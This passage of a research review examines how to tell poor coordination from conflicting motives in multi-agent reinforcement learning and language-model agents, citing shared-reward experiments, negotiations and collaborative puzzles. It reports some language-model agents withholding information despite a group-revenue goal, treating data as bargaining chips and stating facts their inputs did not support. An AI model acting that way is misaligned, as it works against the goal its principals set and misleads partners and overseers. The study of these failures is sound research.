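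To distinguish distrust from mistakes, an experimenter could ask players how likely they think their partner is to choose the team task. Before any investment, a player who answers 60 per cent and chooses the individual task is responding sensibly to doubt, but one who answers 95 per cent and still chooses it has probably made a mistake, is very averse to risk, or wants something other than points.

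## What have shared-reward versions shown in reinforcement learning?

Experimenters can only guess what a student in a public goods game wants, but they set a reinforcement-learning agent's goal directly. The agent starts by acting more or less at random and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. However, while one person can play both versions of a game, each reward scheme produces a different set of agents, so their results may differ simply because one set learned less well.

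In the simplest method, independent learning, each agent treats the others as part of its surroundings. Its policy, usually a neural network, chooses actions based on what the agent observes. After each batch of play, the learning algorithm makes an action more likely if it was followed by more reward than expected, and less likely if it was followed by less. Each agent learns from its own points under individual reward, and from the sum or mean of the group's points under common reward.

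### Pong with nine reward schemes

An early experiment varied a single game from competitive to cooperative. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents to play the video game Pong from the screen image alone. A player who missed the ball always lost 1 point. The player who scored gained 1 point in the competitive version and lost 1 in the cooperative version. Seven versions in between varied the scorer's reward in steps of 0.25.

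Competitive players hit the ball about 7 times per point. The number fell to 4.3 when scoring earned no reward and was still only 6.2 when the scorer lost half a point. It jumped to 410 when the penalty was 0.75 points, and to 655 in the fully cooperative version. In some rallies the players moved to the top edge of the screen and passed the ball straight back and forth. The last two averages are rough, with standard deviations of more than 500, but a gradual change in rewards clearly produced an abrupt change in behaviour.

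When scoring earned no points or lost them, the players also learned not to serve deliberately, because playing could only lose them points. The ball then came into play only when a random action launched it.

Tampuu and colleagues gave the players in this cooperative version a new common goal instead of the sum of their original payoffs, so it is not a shared-payoff control. In ordinary Pong one player's gain is the other's loss, so their payoffs always sum to zero, and players who shared that sum would have nothing to learn from. The experiment shows that one learning method can produce either rivals or partners. It can't be used to measure how much conflict reduced the rivals' joint payoff, because that payoff is zero however they play.

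### Nine dilemmas with five reward schemes

SocialJax, the suite of simulated dilemmas by Guo and colleagues, provides the comparison that Pong lacks. Its agents live in grid worlds and see only the 11-by-11 patch around them. The nine games are:

- **Coins.** Two players earn 1 point for any coin they pick up, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses 2.
- **Harvest (three versions).** Seven agents pick apples worth 1 point each. Apples regrow fastest where at least three others remain nearby, and never where none do. The Open version has no inner walls. In Closed and Partnership, the apples are in rooms with one and two entrances respectively, which agents can guard.
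- **Clean Up.** This is the game with the polluted river and the orchard.
- **Coop Mining.** Iron pays 1 point to a lone miner, and gold pays 8 points to each of two to four agents who mine it together.
- **Mushrooms.** A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent who eats it, while a blue one gives 3 points to be divided among all the others.
- **Gift Refinement.** A token is worth 1 point to an agent who consumes it, but it turns into three tokens when given away, and agents can repeat this once.
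- **Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena.** Agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and the mix they hold determines their payoffs when they meet.

Guo and colleagues trained independent learners under individual reward, common reward and three exchange ratios in between. At a ratio of 0.5, for example, another agent's point counts half as much as one's own. The average returns were:

| Game | Individual | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Common |
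|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
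| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |

Common reward beat individual reward in every game and was the best of the five schemes in five games. The amount of sharing needed varied widely between games. A sharing ratio of 0.25 was nearly enough in Coop Mining but achieved almost nothing in Harvest: Open, where no walls keep greedy neighbours out.

Coins gives the clearest evidence that conflict caused the loss. Players took about 101 coins of their own colour under individual reward and 164 under common reward. Each such coin adds 1 to the joint return, and each coin of the other player's colour subtracts 1. The return of 39 under individual reward therefore implies that those players also took about 62 of each other's coins, or 163 in all. They were just as good at collecting coins as the players with common reward, and differed only in which coins they took.

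In other games, some of the loss may come from distrust. Guo and colleagues mixed agents trained on common reward ("cooperators") with agents trained on individual reward ("defectors") and compared their earnings. In Clean Up, Coop Mining and the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent earned more by defecting if enough others cooperated. In the remaining six games, an agent earned more by defecting if some of the others defected, but by cooperating if all of them cooperated, much as in a stag hunt.

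This test depends on how well the defectors play, and they had trained against other defectors. In Coins, taking the other player's coins carries no penalty for the taker, so a defector that had trained against cooperators would presumably earn more than a cooperator.

### Splitting the loss in Clean Up

The conclusion we draw from Clean Up depends on what we think the agents could have achieved. Individually rewarded agents earned nothing, so zero is a natural floor. If we take the common-reward score of 970 as the attainable level, the coordination shortfall is zero and the conflict shortfall is 100 per cent. But agents trained at a ratio of 0.5 earned 1,780 in the same world, and reward exchange only moves points between agents. With 1,780 as the attainable level,

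coordination shortfall = (1,780 − 970) / 1,780 = 46 per cent

conflict shortfall = (970 − 0) / 1,780 = 54 per cent

Nearly half of a loss that seemed to be entirely due to conflict now looks like poor coordination, although the agents have not changed. The exact split is uncertain because the score of 1,780 has a standard deviation of 340. If the attainable level were one standard deviation lower, at 1,440, the coordination shortfall would be 33 per cent.

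A more serious problem with the second split is that it implies the individually rewarded agents would have lost the same 810 points to poor coordination even without a conflict. If sharing rewards caused the difficulty, that loss is specific to the control and isn't evidence about the original game. But the original game is also difficult, because at least three agents must clean before any apples grow, so a selfish learner that tries cleaning alone sees no benefit for anyone.

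The best score in a table may also be far below the best possible score. In Gift Refinement, common reward gave the highest return, 505, so the coordination shortfall appears to be zero. But a token given away twice becomes nine tokens. If the selfish agents earned their 105 points by keeping what they found, they collected about 105 tokens, which would be worth 945 points after two rounds of gifts. Agents probably can't reach 945 because handing tokens over takes time, but if they could, the shortfall would be 47 per cent.

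### Why sharing can make learning harder

Guo and colleagues suggest that common reward did badly in Clean Up because it makes credit assignment hard. When an agent learns from the group's reward, the other agents' successes and failures act as noise.

To see how this noise grows, suppose the rewards of n agents vary independently, each with variance σ², and one agent tries an action that raises its own reward by d.

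| Reward the agent learns from | Effect of the action | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | d | σ² |
| The group's sum | d | nσ² |
| The group's mean | d/n | σ²/n |

The number of trials needed to tell the effect from chance is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the effect. That ratio is σ²/d² for the agent's own reward and nσ²/d² for either the sum or the mean of the group's rewards. An agent learning from the shared reward in a group of seven therefore needs seven times as many trials as one learning from its own reward. Averaging the rewards instead of summing them does not help, because it shrinks the effect by the same factor as the noise.

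Partial sharing does help. At a ratio of 0.5 in a group of seven, an agent keeps a quarter of its own reward and receives an eighth of each other agent's. The same calculation gives 2.5 times as many trials instead of seven. (Real agents compete for the same apples, so their rewards are not independent and these numbers are only a guide.)

Unlike picking apples, cleaning the river mainly benefits others and barely affects the cleaner's own reward. Sharing rewards therefore makes cleaning easier to learn, but it also makes it harder for an agent to notice what it adds by picking apples. A group with fully shared rewards might end up with too many cleaners.

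Sharing a reward can also produce lazy agents. Suppose two footballers learn from their team's goals, and one becomes a good scorer first. Whenever the weaker player takes a shot, the team does worse than if the stronger one had taken it. The weaker player learns to stop shooting, so it gets no practice and never improves. Both players are rewarded for the same goals, so the weaker one isn't exploiting its teammate.

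*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) studied both problems in tasks without any conflict. Two agents received a single team reward, and each could see only a few squares. In one task, they fetched items from the far side of a maze, earning 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. In another, they had to get past each other in narrow corridors. In a third, an apple was worth 10 points if one agent ate it and 1 if the other did, so the lower-scoring agent had to clear a path and leave the apples alone.

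As a remedy, they proposed value decomposition, which gives each agent its own estimate of the future reward an action will bring. The algorithm trains these estimates so that their sum predicts the team's reward. If one agent delivers an item while the other is out of sight, the first agent's estimate can account for the points, so the algorithm no longer has to attribute them to the second agent's actions.

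Sunehag and colleagues compared the methods on seven combinations of task and map, with ten training runs each. Value decomposition did much better than independent learning and better than a single learner that controlled both agents. An experimenter who tested only independent learners would have found a large coordination shortfall, much of which disappeared with another algorithm.

One agent still became lazy in the fetching task when the maze had a single corridor. Giving both agents the same network solved this, because each agent could then do whatever the other learned. But sharing a network caused problems in the apple task, where one agent's rewards were ten times as large as the other's.

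### Teams within the group

Several experiments support the prediction about cleaners. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) trained six agents in a version of Clean Up as one team of six, two teams of three, three teams of two, or without teams. They ran the training eight times for each arrangement. Teammates each received their team's mean reward.

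The smaller teams earned more than the team of six, even though the smaller teams' interests partly conflicted. They usually settled on two cleaners and four pickers, the most productive division of labour in the experiment. The team of six usually ended up with four cleaners and two pickers.

The following year, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, gave each agent a weighted mix of its own reward, the mean of its two-agent team and the mean of the whole group. They tested 21 mixes, again with eight runs each. These four show the pattern:

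| Own reward | Team mean | Group mean | Average reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 230.3 |
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 305.5 |
| 20% | 80% | 0% | 299.4 |
| 40% | 60% | 0% | 249.8 |

Adding 20 per cent self-interest to full sharing raised the average reward by a third. In the run the researchers present as typical, it also changed the group from four cleaners and two pickers to two cleaners and four pickers. With six agents, this mix gives another agent's point 0.4 times the weight of one's own, close to the ratio of 0.5 that worked best in SocialJax. Its average reward was the highest of 21, so it probably owes something to luck, but the five best mixes all beat full sharing by about 30 per cent or more.

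If 305.5 is the attainable level and the floor is zero, full sharing has a coordination shortfall of 25 per cent, compared with 46 per cent in SocialJax. The two versions of the game differ in several ways, including the number of agents and the training set-up, so neither figure is a fixed property of Clean Up.

In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of team size by training a single team with no outsiders, so its members never had conflicting interests. In their simplest environment, visiting one location switches on a reward that agents can collect at another. A lone agent obtained 25.2 per cent of the best possible reward, while a pair obtained 66.5 per cent of the best possible for two. Adding more agents brought diminishing returns.

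A lone agent has nobody to exploit or coordinate with, so neither conflict nor poor teamwork can explain its loss. It failed to learn that the switch was worth visiting because visiting it gives no immediate reward. An agent with a partner often receives a share of what the partner is collecting at that moment, which makes the switch attractive. Sharing rewards can therefore raise scores by making a task easier to learn, even when there is no conflict to remove. In a game like Clean Up, we would count that improvement as part of the conflict shortfall.

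In their Clean Up experiments, the average reward per agent was highest in teams of two or four and fell in larger teams. With six agents, three became cleaners, and two of these worked on the same stretch of river. The researchers attribute the decline to credit assignment. But larger teams also had to share the same orchard among more agents, so the average might have fallen even with perfect play.

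Radke and colleagues also offer a proof that an agent's actions carry less information about the team's reward as the team grows. The proof relies on the shrinking variance of the mean reward, which they give as σ²/√n, although it should be σ²/n for independent rewards. This error does not affect the direction of the result. A more serious objection is that agents who learn from the summed reward have just as much trouble identifying their own contributions, even though the variance of the sum grows with team size. The difficulty depends on the size of an action's effect relative to the noise.

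### Do the repairs work?

In SocialJax, value decomposition beat independent learning with individual reward in at least six of the nine games, but Guo and colleagues report that it performed poorly in the harder dilemmas. They attribute this to its assumption that the team's value is the sum of separate parts. In Clean Up, the first two cleaners achieve nothing without a third, so the value of cleaning depends on what the other agents are doing, which a sum of fixed values for each agent's action cannot represent.

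A centralised critic is a more flexible fix. During training, a separate network takes in all the agents' observations and predicts the group's future reward. Each agent learns from the difference between this prediction and the result, but still acts on its own observations. In SocialJax this method, called MAPPO, did well in Clean Up and Mushrooms. But its training was less stable, and it did worse than independent learning with common reward in Harvest: Partnership and Gift Refinement.

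These comparisons may partly reflect different settings. In the published settings for Clean Up, independent learners collected 256,000 time steps of play before each round of updates, while MAPPO collected only 400. Over the 300 million steps of training, the independent learners had about 1,200 rounds of updates and MAPPO had 750,000. MAPPO's learning rate was also twice as high. These settings may suit each algorithm, but the differences make it hard to know how much of a gap in scores comes from the critic.

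The two versions of a game need equal tuning. Tuning an algorithm on common reward and reusing the settings for individual reward favors the common-reward control and inflates the shortfall attributed to conflicting motives. Tuning only on individual reward has the opposite effect.

In another set of experiments, Guo and colleagues gave agents a "social value orientation", which specified how much the others should earn relative to the agent itself. They first chose the strength of this preference for fully altruistic agents, then kept it while making the agents more selfish. Agents at the selfish end of this scale lose reward whenever the others earn something, which does not happen under plain individual reward. These agents earned 6 points in Mushrooms, compared with 232 under plain individual reward. An experimenter who used them as the selfish baseline would blame ordinary self-interest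 for a loss caused by something closer to spite.

Unequal tuning also complicates a study by Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*. They trained pairs of agents on either their own reward, the mean reward, or a formula that combines concern for the partner with a dislike of unequal returns. In a version of Clean Up where cleaning often failed, the joint reward per time step was 0.12 with agents' own rewards, 0.18 with the mean reward and 0.31 with the formula. In Harvest, it was 0.49, 0.58 and 0.72, in the same order.

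The mean-reward agents in Clean Up have a coordination shortfall of 42 per cent, and the conflict shortfall is 19 per cent, taking 0.31 as the attainable level and zero as the floor. Under mean reward, one agent did all the cleaning in each of the ten runs, while the formula led both agents to clean in nine of ten. So even a group of two can divide its work badly under shared reward.

The researchers chose the formula's two parameters in a preliminary search. The mean reward has no such parameters, so the formula had more chances to do well. This makes the comparison between reward schemes less even than it looks, though 0.31 is still attainable, since agents did earn it.

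Varying the sharing ratio, as in SocialJax, is an easy way to check whether common reward has held agents back. Other ratios scored higher than common reward in four of the nine games, although the gains in Coop Mining and Mushrooms were small. This did not help in Gift Refinement, where even a ratio of 0.75 reduced the return from 505 to 342. A game with partial sharing may still contain some conflict, so its score is useful evidence of what agents can attain but does not replace the common-reward control.

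Choosing the best of several noisy scores makes the attainable level look too high. If five ratios were equally good and each mean score had a standard error of 20 points, the highest mean would be about 23 points above the true value on average. The experimenter can avoid this bias by choosing the ratio with one set of training runs and measuring its score with new ones.

Sharing the mean reward rather than the sum keeps rewards on their original scale. This matters because many algorithms weigh reward against something else, such as a small bonus for trying varied actions. In a group of seven, the sum is seven times the mean, so the same bonus counts for a seventh as much and the agents may explore less. Unless the algorithm rescales rewards automatically, the shared-reward version would then differ from the original game in exploration as well as in conflict.

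No single fix works everywhere, so the safest estimate of the attainable score is the highest that any algorithm reaches under any reward scheme, confirmed in new runs. This rule does not work for the original game, because the algorithm with the highest joint payoff there may simply be the worst at learning to exploit others.

In prisoner's dilemma experiments by Radke and colleagues in 2022, thirty agents were divided into teams that shared their rewards, and they met in random pairs. An agent that cooperated lost 1 point and gave its partner 5. Agents could see which team a partner belonged to, and defecting against an outsider always saved their own team a point in that round. They still learned to cooperate with outsiders as well as teammates. When cooperating gave the partner only 2 points, they defected against outsiders.

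High joint payoffs of this kind may occur because the agents failed to learn which actions increase their own rewards. For the original game, an experimenter could instead retrain one agent at a time while the others stay fixed, and prefer the algorithm whose agents gain least from retraining. The experimenter should still use the same number of algorithms, settings and training runs for both versions.

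### Skill at learning and skill at acting

After training ends, the reward scheme has no further influence on agents that do not observe their rewards. The agents that earned 1,780 in Clean Up at a ratio of 0.5 would behave in the same way, and earn just as much, if the experimenter now scored them by common reward. The control score of 970 therefore does not show a limit on how well such agents can coordinate. It shows how much coordination one training method produced from a shared signal. (The agents also trained alongside the partners they played with, so even a high score may depend on conventions that unfamiliar partners would not know.)

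An experimenter could investigate the 810-point gap by switching the agents trained at 0.5 to common reward and continuing their training. If their score stayed near 1,780, common reward would be enough to maintain a good division of labour, and the original learners would have simply failed to find one. If it fell towards 970, the shared signal would be too weak to preserve even a solution the agents already had.

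Credit assignment also affects language models trained on a team's reward. In *COSAC* (2026), four copies of a small language model answered science questions one after another and earned a reward for agreeing on the correct answer. A method that estimated each agent's contribution reached a final team reward of 0.910, compared with 0.838 for one that did not. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.04, so the size of the gain is not well established.

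Developers who plan to train agents on a team's reward need to know about such learning problems, because they will limit the finished system. But testing whether an existing system fails because of conflict requires a control that uses the agents as they are. Retraining them on a common reward would replace them with different agents, and the results would again measure the training method.

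## What have shared-payoff tests shown about language-model agents?

An experimenter can run the control on a language model without retraining it. The same model plays both versions, and only its instructions change. They tell it to maximise its own points in the original game and the group's points in the control. However, these instructions only describe the payoff, whereas training pushes a reinforcement-learning agent towards whatever earns its reward. The language model may misread the instructions, ignore them or respond to some other cue in the prompt.

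### One negotiation, two objectives

Liao and colleagues ran a matched pair of this kind in 2024, using the negotiation over books, hats and balls. Two copies of a model bargained either for their own scores or for the sum of both scores (λ = 0 and λ = 1 in the formula given earlier). The best possible deals are worth an average of 15 points to the pair, and a pair that fails to agree gets nothing, so 15 and zero can serve as the ceiling and the floor. Liao and colleagues report own-score results per player. Doubling them puts both versions on the same scale:

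| Model | Joint payoff, own scores | Joint payoff, shared scores | Coordination shortfall | Conflict shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 41% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 before training | 0.8 | 0.7 | 95% | −1% |
| GPT-3.5 after training | 11.6 | 12.1 | 19% | 3% |

Copies of an April 2024 version of GPT-4 fell 6.4 points short of the best joint payoff when each bargained for itself, and 6.2 points short when they shared a goal. Nearly all of the loss remained without hard bargaining, though the own-score result alone might have suggested that as the cause.

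Conflict could still matter a good deal if better players played this game. Liao and colleagues calculate that Pareto-optimal deals, in which neither player can gain without the other losing, are worth an average of 6.6 points per player, or 13.2 per pair. If two expert but selfish bargainers reached each of these deals equally often, conflict would lower their score by 1.8 points, or 12 per cent of the range. It lowered GPT-4's score by only 0.2 points, perhaps because poor coordination had already lost so many.

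A January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 reached a valid agreement in only 6.8 per cent of games under either objective. With scores this close to the minimum, the comparison shows little about conflict, and rounding alone could explain the negative shortfall. Liao and colleagues then trained the model separately for each objective. In each round, it played 500 games against itself and was trained on those with above-average scores.

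After ten rounds, the two versions' average scores differed little because two larger differences partly offset each other. The own-score models agreed more often, in 96.4 per cent of games compared with 91.0 per cent for the shared-score models, but their deals were worth less. Dividing the average scores by these rates gives about 12.0 points per agreed deal for own-score pairs and 13.3 for shared-score pairs. About 98 per cent of the shared-score deals were Pareto-optimal, compared with 48 per cent of the own-score deals. If the shared-score models had agreed as often as the own-score models, they would have averaged 12.8 points, and the conflict shortfall would have been 8 per cent instead of 3.

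Most of the improvement from training came from basic competence. The trained models followed the rules, stopped inventing items and proposed what they had agreed to. The share of messages with an inconsistency fell from 27 to 6 per cent in own-score games and from 24 to 4 per cent in shared-score games. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so current models no longer have these shortfalls, but the same arithmetic would apply to them.

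### When the wording changes too

Before training, GPT-3.5 made errors, such as sending a message and a proposal at the same time, in 14 per cent of own-score games and 56 per cent of shared-score games. Five errors in a row ended a game with no points for either player, which happened in 1 per cent of own-score games and 22 per cent of shared-score games. The shared-score games, which served as the control, were therefore harder for a reason that had little to do with coordination or conflict.

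Abandoned games barely affected these results because both scores were close to zero, but they could seriously distort results for better players. Suppose two agents would earn 60 points in the control and 50 in the original if they finished every game. With the same rates of abandoned games, they would average 46.8 and 49.5, so conflict would appear to raise scores slightly when it actually lowers them.

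The own-score prompt also included an instruction to "push back" on suggestions that would leave the model with too few points. Removing that instruction from the control changes the advice as well as the goal, but keeping it encourages partners with the same goal to argue.

To check whether poor prompts explained GPT-3.5's low scores, Liao and colleagues wrote ten alternative prompts for each version of the game and ran 100 games with each prompt. Average scores in the shared version ranged from 0.25 to 1.17. But with about six deals per hundred games, chance alone would produce a range of about 0.8, so we can't tell from this test how much the wording mattered.

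Chen, Sun and colleagues reported a larger effect in *CollabSim* (June 2026). They had groups of agents play a public goods game, dividing money between private investments and a group fund. Some agents had only a basic persona and the rules. Others also had advice drawn from research on teamwork, such as keeping track of teammates' intentions and maintaining a shared understanding.

With the advice, the share of investments going to the group fund rose from 0 to 83 per cent for Claude 4.6 Sonnet and from 0 to 57 per cent for Qwen3.6. It hardly changed for GPT-5.5 (3.5 and 3.7 per cent). The payoffs were the same throughout. If a shared-score prompt calls the players a team and the own-score prompt does not, that word may account for some of the difference between the versions.

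One way to separate coordination skill from conflicting motives is to change a single number in a game's payoffs. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which two agents each choose between making a query, which subtracts k from the agent's payoff, and working locally. If both query, each earns 0.65 − k. If both work locally, each earns 0.35. If only one queries, it loses k and the other earns 0.50. When k is below 0.15, an agent does best to query if its partner does. When k is between 0.15 and 0.30, both still earn more if both query than if both work locally, but each earns more by working locally while the other queries.

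An experimenter could therefore use k = 0.20 for the original game and k = 0.10 for the control, with the same wording in both prompts. The drawback is that the control is a stag hunt in which an agent should query only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that its partner will. Sharing the mean payoff at k = 0.20 would lower the required confidence to 40 per cent, but the prompt would need a new sentence about who receives what.

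### Does a model pursue the payoff in its instructions?

Even when prompts are perfectly matched, the model may not be trying to do what they ask. The information-sharing experiment by Yadav and colleagues, published in 2026 with models from 2025, shows how hard it is to tell. Each of the ten agents always has two open tasks, and each task requires four specific pieces of information out of 100. A public directory lists which agents hold each piece, and agents keep a copy of anything they send.

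Each completed task adds $10,000 to the revenue of the agent that submits it, although the instructions set the whole system's revenue as the goal. A scripted team sets the ceiling by requesting every missing piece from every holder, answering every request truthfully and submitting each task as soon as it is ready.

Yadav and colleagues automated requests and replies separately to tell unwillingness from lack of skill. A low score should reflect unwillingness to share when software makes all the requests, and a lack of skill when software answers them all. In a separate test with nothing automated, they added a $1,000 bonus to an agent's revenue for each piece it shared, equal to a tenth of a task's value. The table gives completed tasks over 20 rounds as a percentage of the ceiling.

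| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated | Sharing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 49.0 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 79.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 61.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 fit this scheme well. They did very well when they only had to answer requests, so they were willing to share. They lost more tasks by not asking for what they needed. The bonus made little difference to them, but it nearly tripled the number of tasks o3 completed, from 34 to 100, which is hard to explain if o3 simply didn't know how to share.

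The results for o3-mini do not fit the claim that its low score with automated requests shows unwillingness to share. It answered 94.6 per cent of requests when nothing was automated and still answered 76.5 per cent when requests were automated. (An appendix gives 70.5 per cent instead of 94.6 for what appear to be the same runs, which would mean that its answer rate did not fall at all.) An agent that wanted to hoard information would presumably have done so in both conditions.

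The message counts make the earlier suggestion that automatic requests overwhelmed o3-mini less convincing. Multiplying tasks by messages per task gives roughly four requests and replies per agent per round with automation, and just over two without it. The agents also had to read a growing history of these messages. Whatever went wrong, the automated condition did not isolate willingness for this model.

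Even for o3, withholding was only part of the failure. With nothing automated, it submitted only 45 per cent of the tasks for which it already had all four pieces. Submitting a ready task benefits both the agent and the group, so neither selfishness nor generosity explains failing to submit it. The bonus raised this figure to 77 per cent, although it did not reward submitting. The share of requests that o3 answered rose less, from 60 to 69 per cent. The bonus may have worked partly by making the agents more active or by drawing their attention to the rules of the task.

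Besides bad motives and incompetence, a third possibility is that an agent wants the group to do well but is mistaken about how to achieve it. In one private thought, o3 wrote that a piece with a value of 100 "will be a great bargaining chip", but that value was only the piece's content and had no effect on what a task earned. If o3 mistook the exercise for a market, it may have thought that driving a good bargain was the way to raise revenue. o3 used words such as "leverage" and "trade" about 27 times per thousand words in its private thoughts, compared with about once for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

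Explicit rules also helped. When the prompt told agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit at once, o3's output rose by 83 per cent. o3 may have misunderstood the task without these rules, or a direct order to share may have overridden its reluctance, and the higher output doesn't show which.

The prompt itself may have encouraged rivalry, because it showed each agent a board of all ten agents' revenues with that agent's own entry marked. When Yadav and colleagues removed the board, public system messages and the agents' records of their earlier thoughts, seven of the eight models they tested completed more tasks, though two of them improved by less than 4 per cent. The eighth, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 15 per cent fewer. Because all three elements were removed together, we can't attribute these effects to the board alone.

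A low score in a game with a shared goal can therefore mean that agents lack skill, misunderstand the game or pursue a different goal from the one they were given. Running the same environment with an instruction to maximise one's own revenue would help to distinguish these explanations. If o3 also completed about 17 per cent of the tasks under that instruction, the sentence about the group's revenue probably made no difference. An experimenter could then show the agents only the system's total to see whether the individual scores had distracted them.

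### Two agents against one

Another way to check for lack of skill is to give the whole job to one agent. Sun, Wang and colleagues did this with 11 models and 32 puzzles in *The Collaboration Tax* (August 2026). In one puzzle, two agents must find a route through a maze, but each sees only some of the cells. Others involve relationships in a family tree or scheduling events. Each pair submits one answer and receives one score, so its members have no individual results to compare, unlike the agents on the revenue board.

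Sun and colleagues compared three arrangements. One agent saw the whole puzzle, one agent received both partial views and had to merge them, or two copies of a model received one view each and exchanged messages. The differences between these arrangements divide up the pair's loss, on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1:

| Type of puzzle | Lost by one agent with the whole puzzle | Further loss from merging two views | Further loss from working as a pair | Pair's score |
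|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Relational | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Constraint satisfaction | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.74 |

In the spatial puzzles, a common-interest control without a solo run would show a coordination shortfall of 57 per cent. Nearly half of that comes from the difficulty of the puzzles and would remain even if the agents worked together perfectly. One agent can easily merge the two views, so most of the rest comes from having to merge them through conversation. On average, pairs scored 28 per cent lower than agents working alone. The weakest models lost about half of their solo score, while GPT-5's score fell only from 0.99 to 0.93.

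Four failures recur in the transcripts: agents state facts that neither view supports, don't ask for what they are missing, don't combine the two views, or accept an answer without checking it. In one run, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped the rows and columns of its street map and reported walls that did not exist. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls. In another run, two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on the first move through a maze and then ended the conversation.

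About two-thirds of failed runs had at least two of these faults. Sun and colleagues tested whether the faults caused the losses by adding a rule against each one to the prompt. The rules recovered 38 per cent of the loss (±14 percentage points). The average conversation also fell from 18 turns to 16, so longer conversations don't explain the improvement.

A solo score is a useful benchmark, but pairs can exceed it. On the constraint puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents did slightly better than one agent. Sun and colleagues let the solo agent revise its answer once because a conversation gives paired agents several chances to reconsider theirs. The revision raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's solo score from 0.90 to 0.95. Without it, the drop in score from working in a pair would have looked smaller.

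Programming tasks show similar losses. In *CooperBench* (January 2026), two agents each added one feature to a program, while a solo agent added both. Every model did worse in pairs than alone, and letting the agents communicate did not help. In a test with larger groups, the success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. If each extra agent only added one more feature with the same independent chance of failure, the success rate would be about 57 per cent with three agents and 47 per cent with four. The steeper fall suggests that the agents interfered with one another's work more as the group grew.

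Better instructions do not necessarily close the gap. *The Specification Gap* (March 2026) compared one agent that wrote a whole program with two that each wrote part of it. Splitting the work between copies of Claude Sonnet or Claude Haiku lowered the score by 25 to 39 percentage points, and the loss was at least 25 points even when the specification named the data structures that both agents should use.

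Having agents work in sequence instead of in parallel can be more effective. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (November 2026) tested six configurations of open-weight models on tasks with two requirements. When the requirements contradicted each other, agents working in parallel satisfied both in 19 per cent of cases. A single hand-off from one agent to the other raised this to 60 per cent, the same as for one agent that knew both requirements, at about the same cost. When the requirements complemented each other, the hand-off raised success from 53 to 71 per cent.

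In these contradictory tasks, one exchange of work removed the loss without changing either agent's goal. The loss could easily be mistaken for the result of conflicting interests, because the agents had incompatible requirements and overwrote each other's code. Before blaming rivalry in a team of coding agents, an evaluator should check whether each agent knows what the others are trying to do.

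### Failure categories and mixed test batteries

Researchers can also look for the cause of a failure in agents' messages and explanations. In CollabSim, Chen and colleagues used four classic group experiments and sorted the failures into three categories: agents did not coordinate around a shared goal, did not balance individual and group incentives, or did not make sure they understood each other's information. In one example of the last category, a guide in a map-drawing task gave directions by a landmark without checking that the follower could find it.

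The other two categories are harder to tell apart. The example of poor coordination around a shared goal comes from Shape Factory, in which agents manufacture shapes and trade them to fill their orders. Near the deadline, one agent stopped trading and made all the shapes it needed. But agents in this game earn separately, so it may have been protecting its own earnings. If it did the same when all the agents pooled their earnings, poor coordination would be the more likely explanation.

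The example of conflicting incentives is an agent in the investment game that saw the others investing privately and decided that the guaranteed private return was "too reliable to risk on the group pot". This sounds more like distrust or caution than greed, though it could be greed. A version with pooled earnings would again help to tell these motives apart, because an agent would gain nothing by keeping its money out of the fund while others paid in.

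One task in such a collection can serve as the control for another only if both require the same skills. With basic personas, GPT-5.5 agents always voted for the right candidate in a task that required them to pool information, but put only 3.5 per cent of their investments into the group fund. Claude 4.6 Sonnet agents never chose the right candidate and never invested in the fund. If the vote were the control for the investment task, the GPT-5.5 agents would look skilled and selfish, and the Claude agents would look unskilled, so we couldn't tell whether they were selfish. But choosing a candidate and investing money require different skills. The voting results are also always 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent, which suggests that each is based on very few groups of three.

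*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports results from April 2026 covering 51,906 trials of 38 games with 25 models. Coordination scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85, while cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Differences in coordination skill therefore seem unlikely to explain the differences in cooperation.

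That conclusion is probably right for the prisoner's dilemma, but mainly because the game requires so little coordination. The same coordination scores would be a poor baseline for a simulated fishery, where agents have to divide up the work. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that copies of a model do well in games where they need to make the same choice and badly in games where they need to make different ones. Averaging scores across both kinds of game would overestimate how well the copies could assign one boat to each fishing ground.

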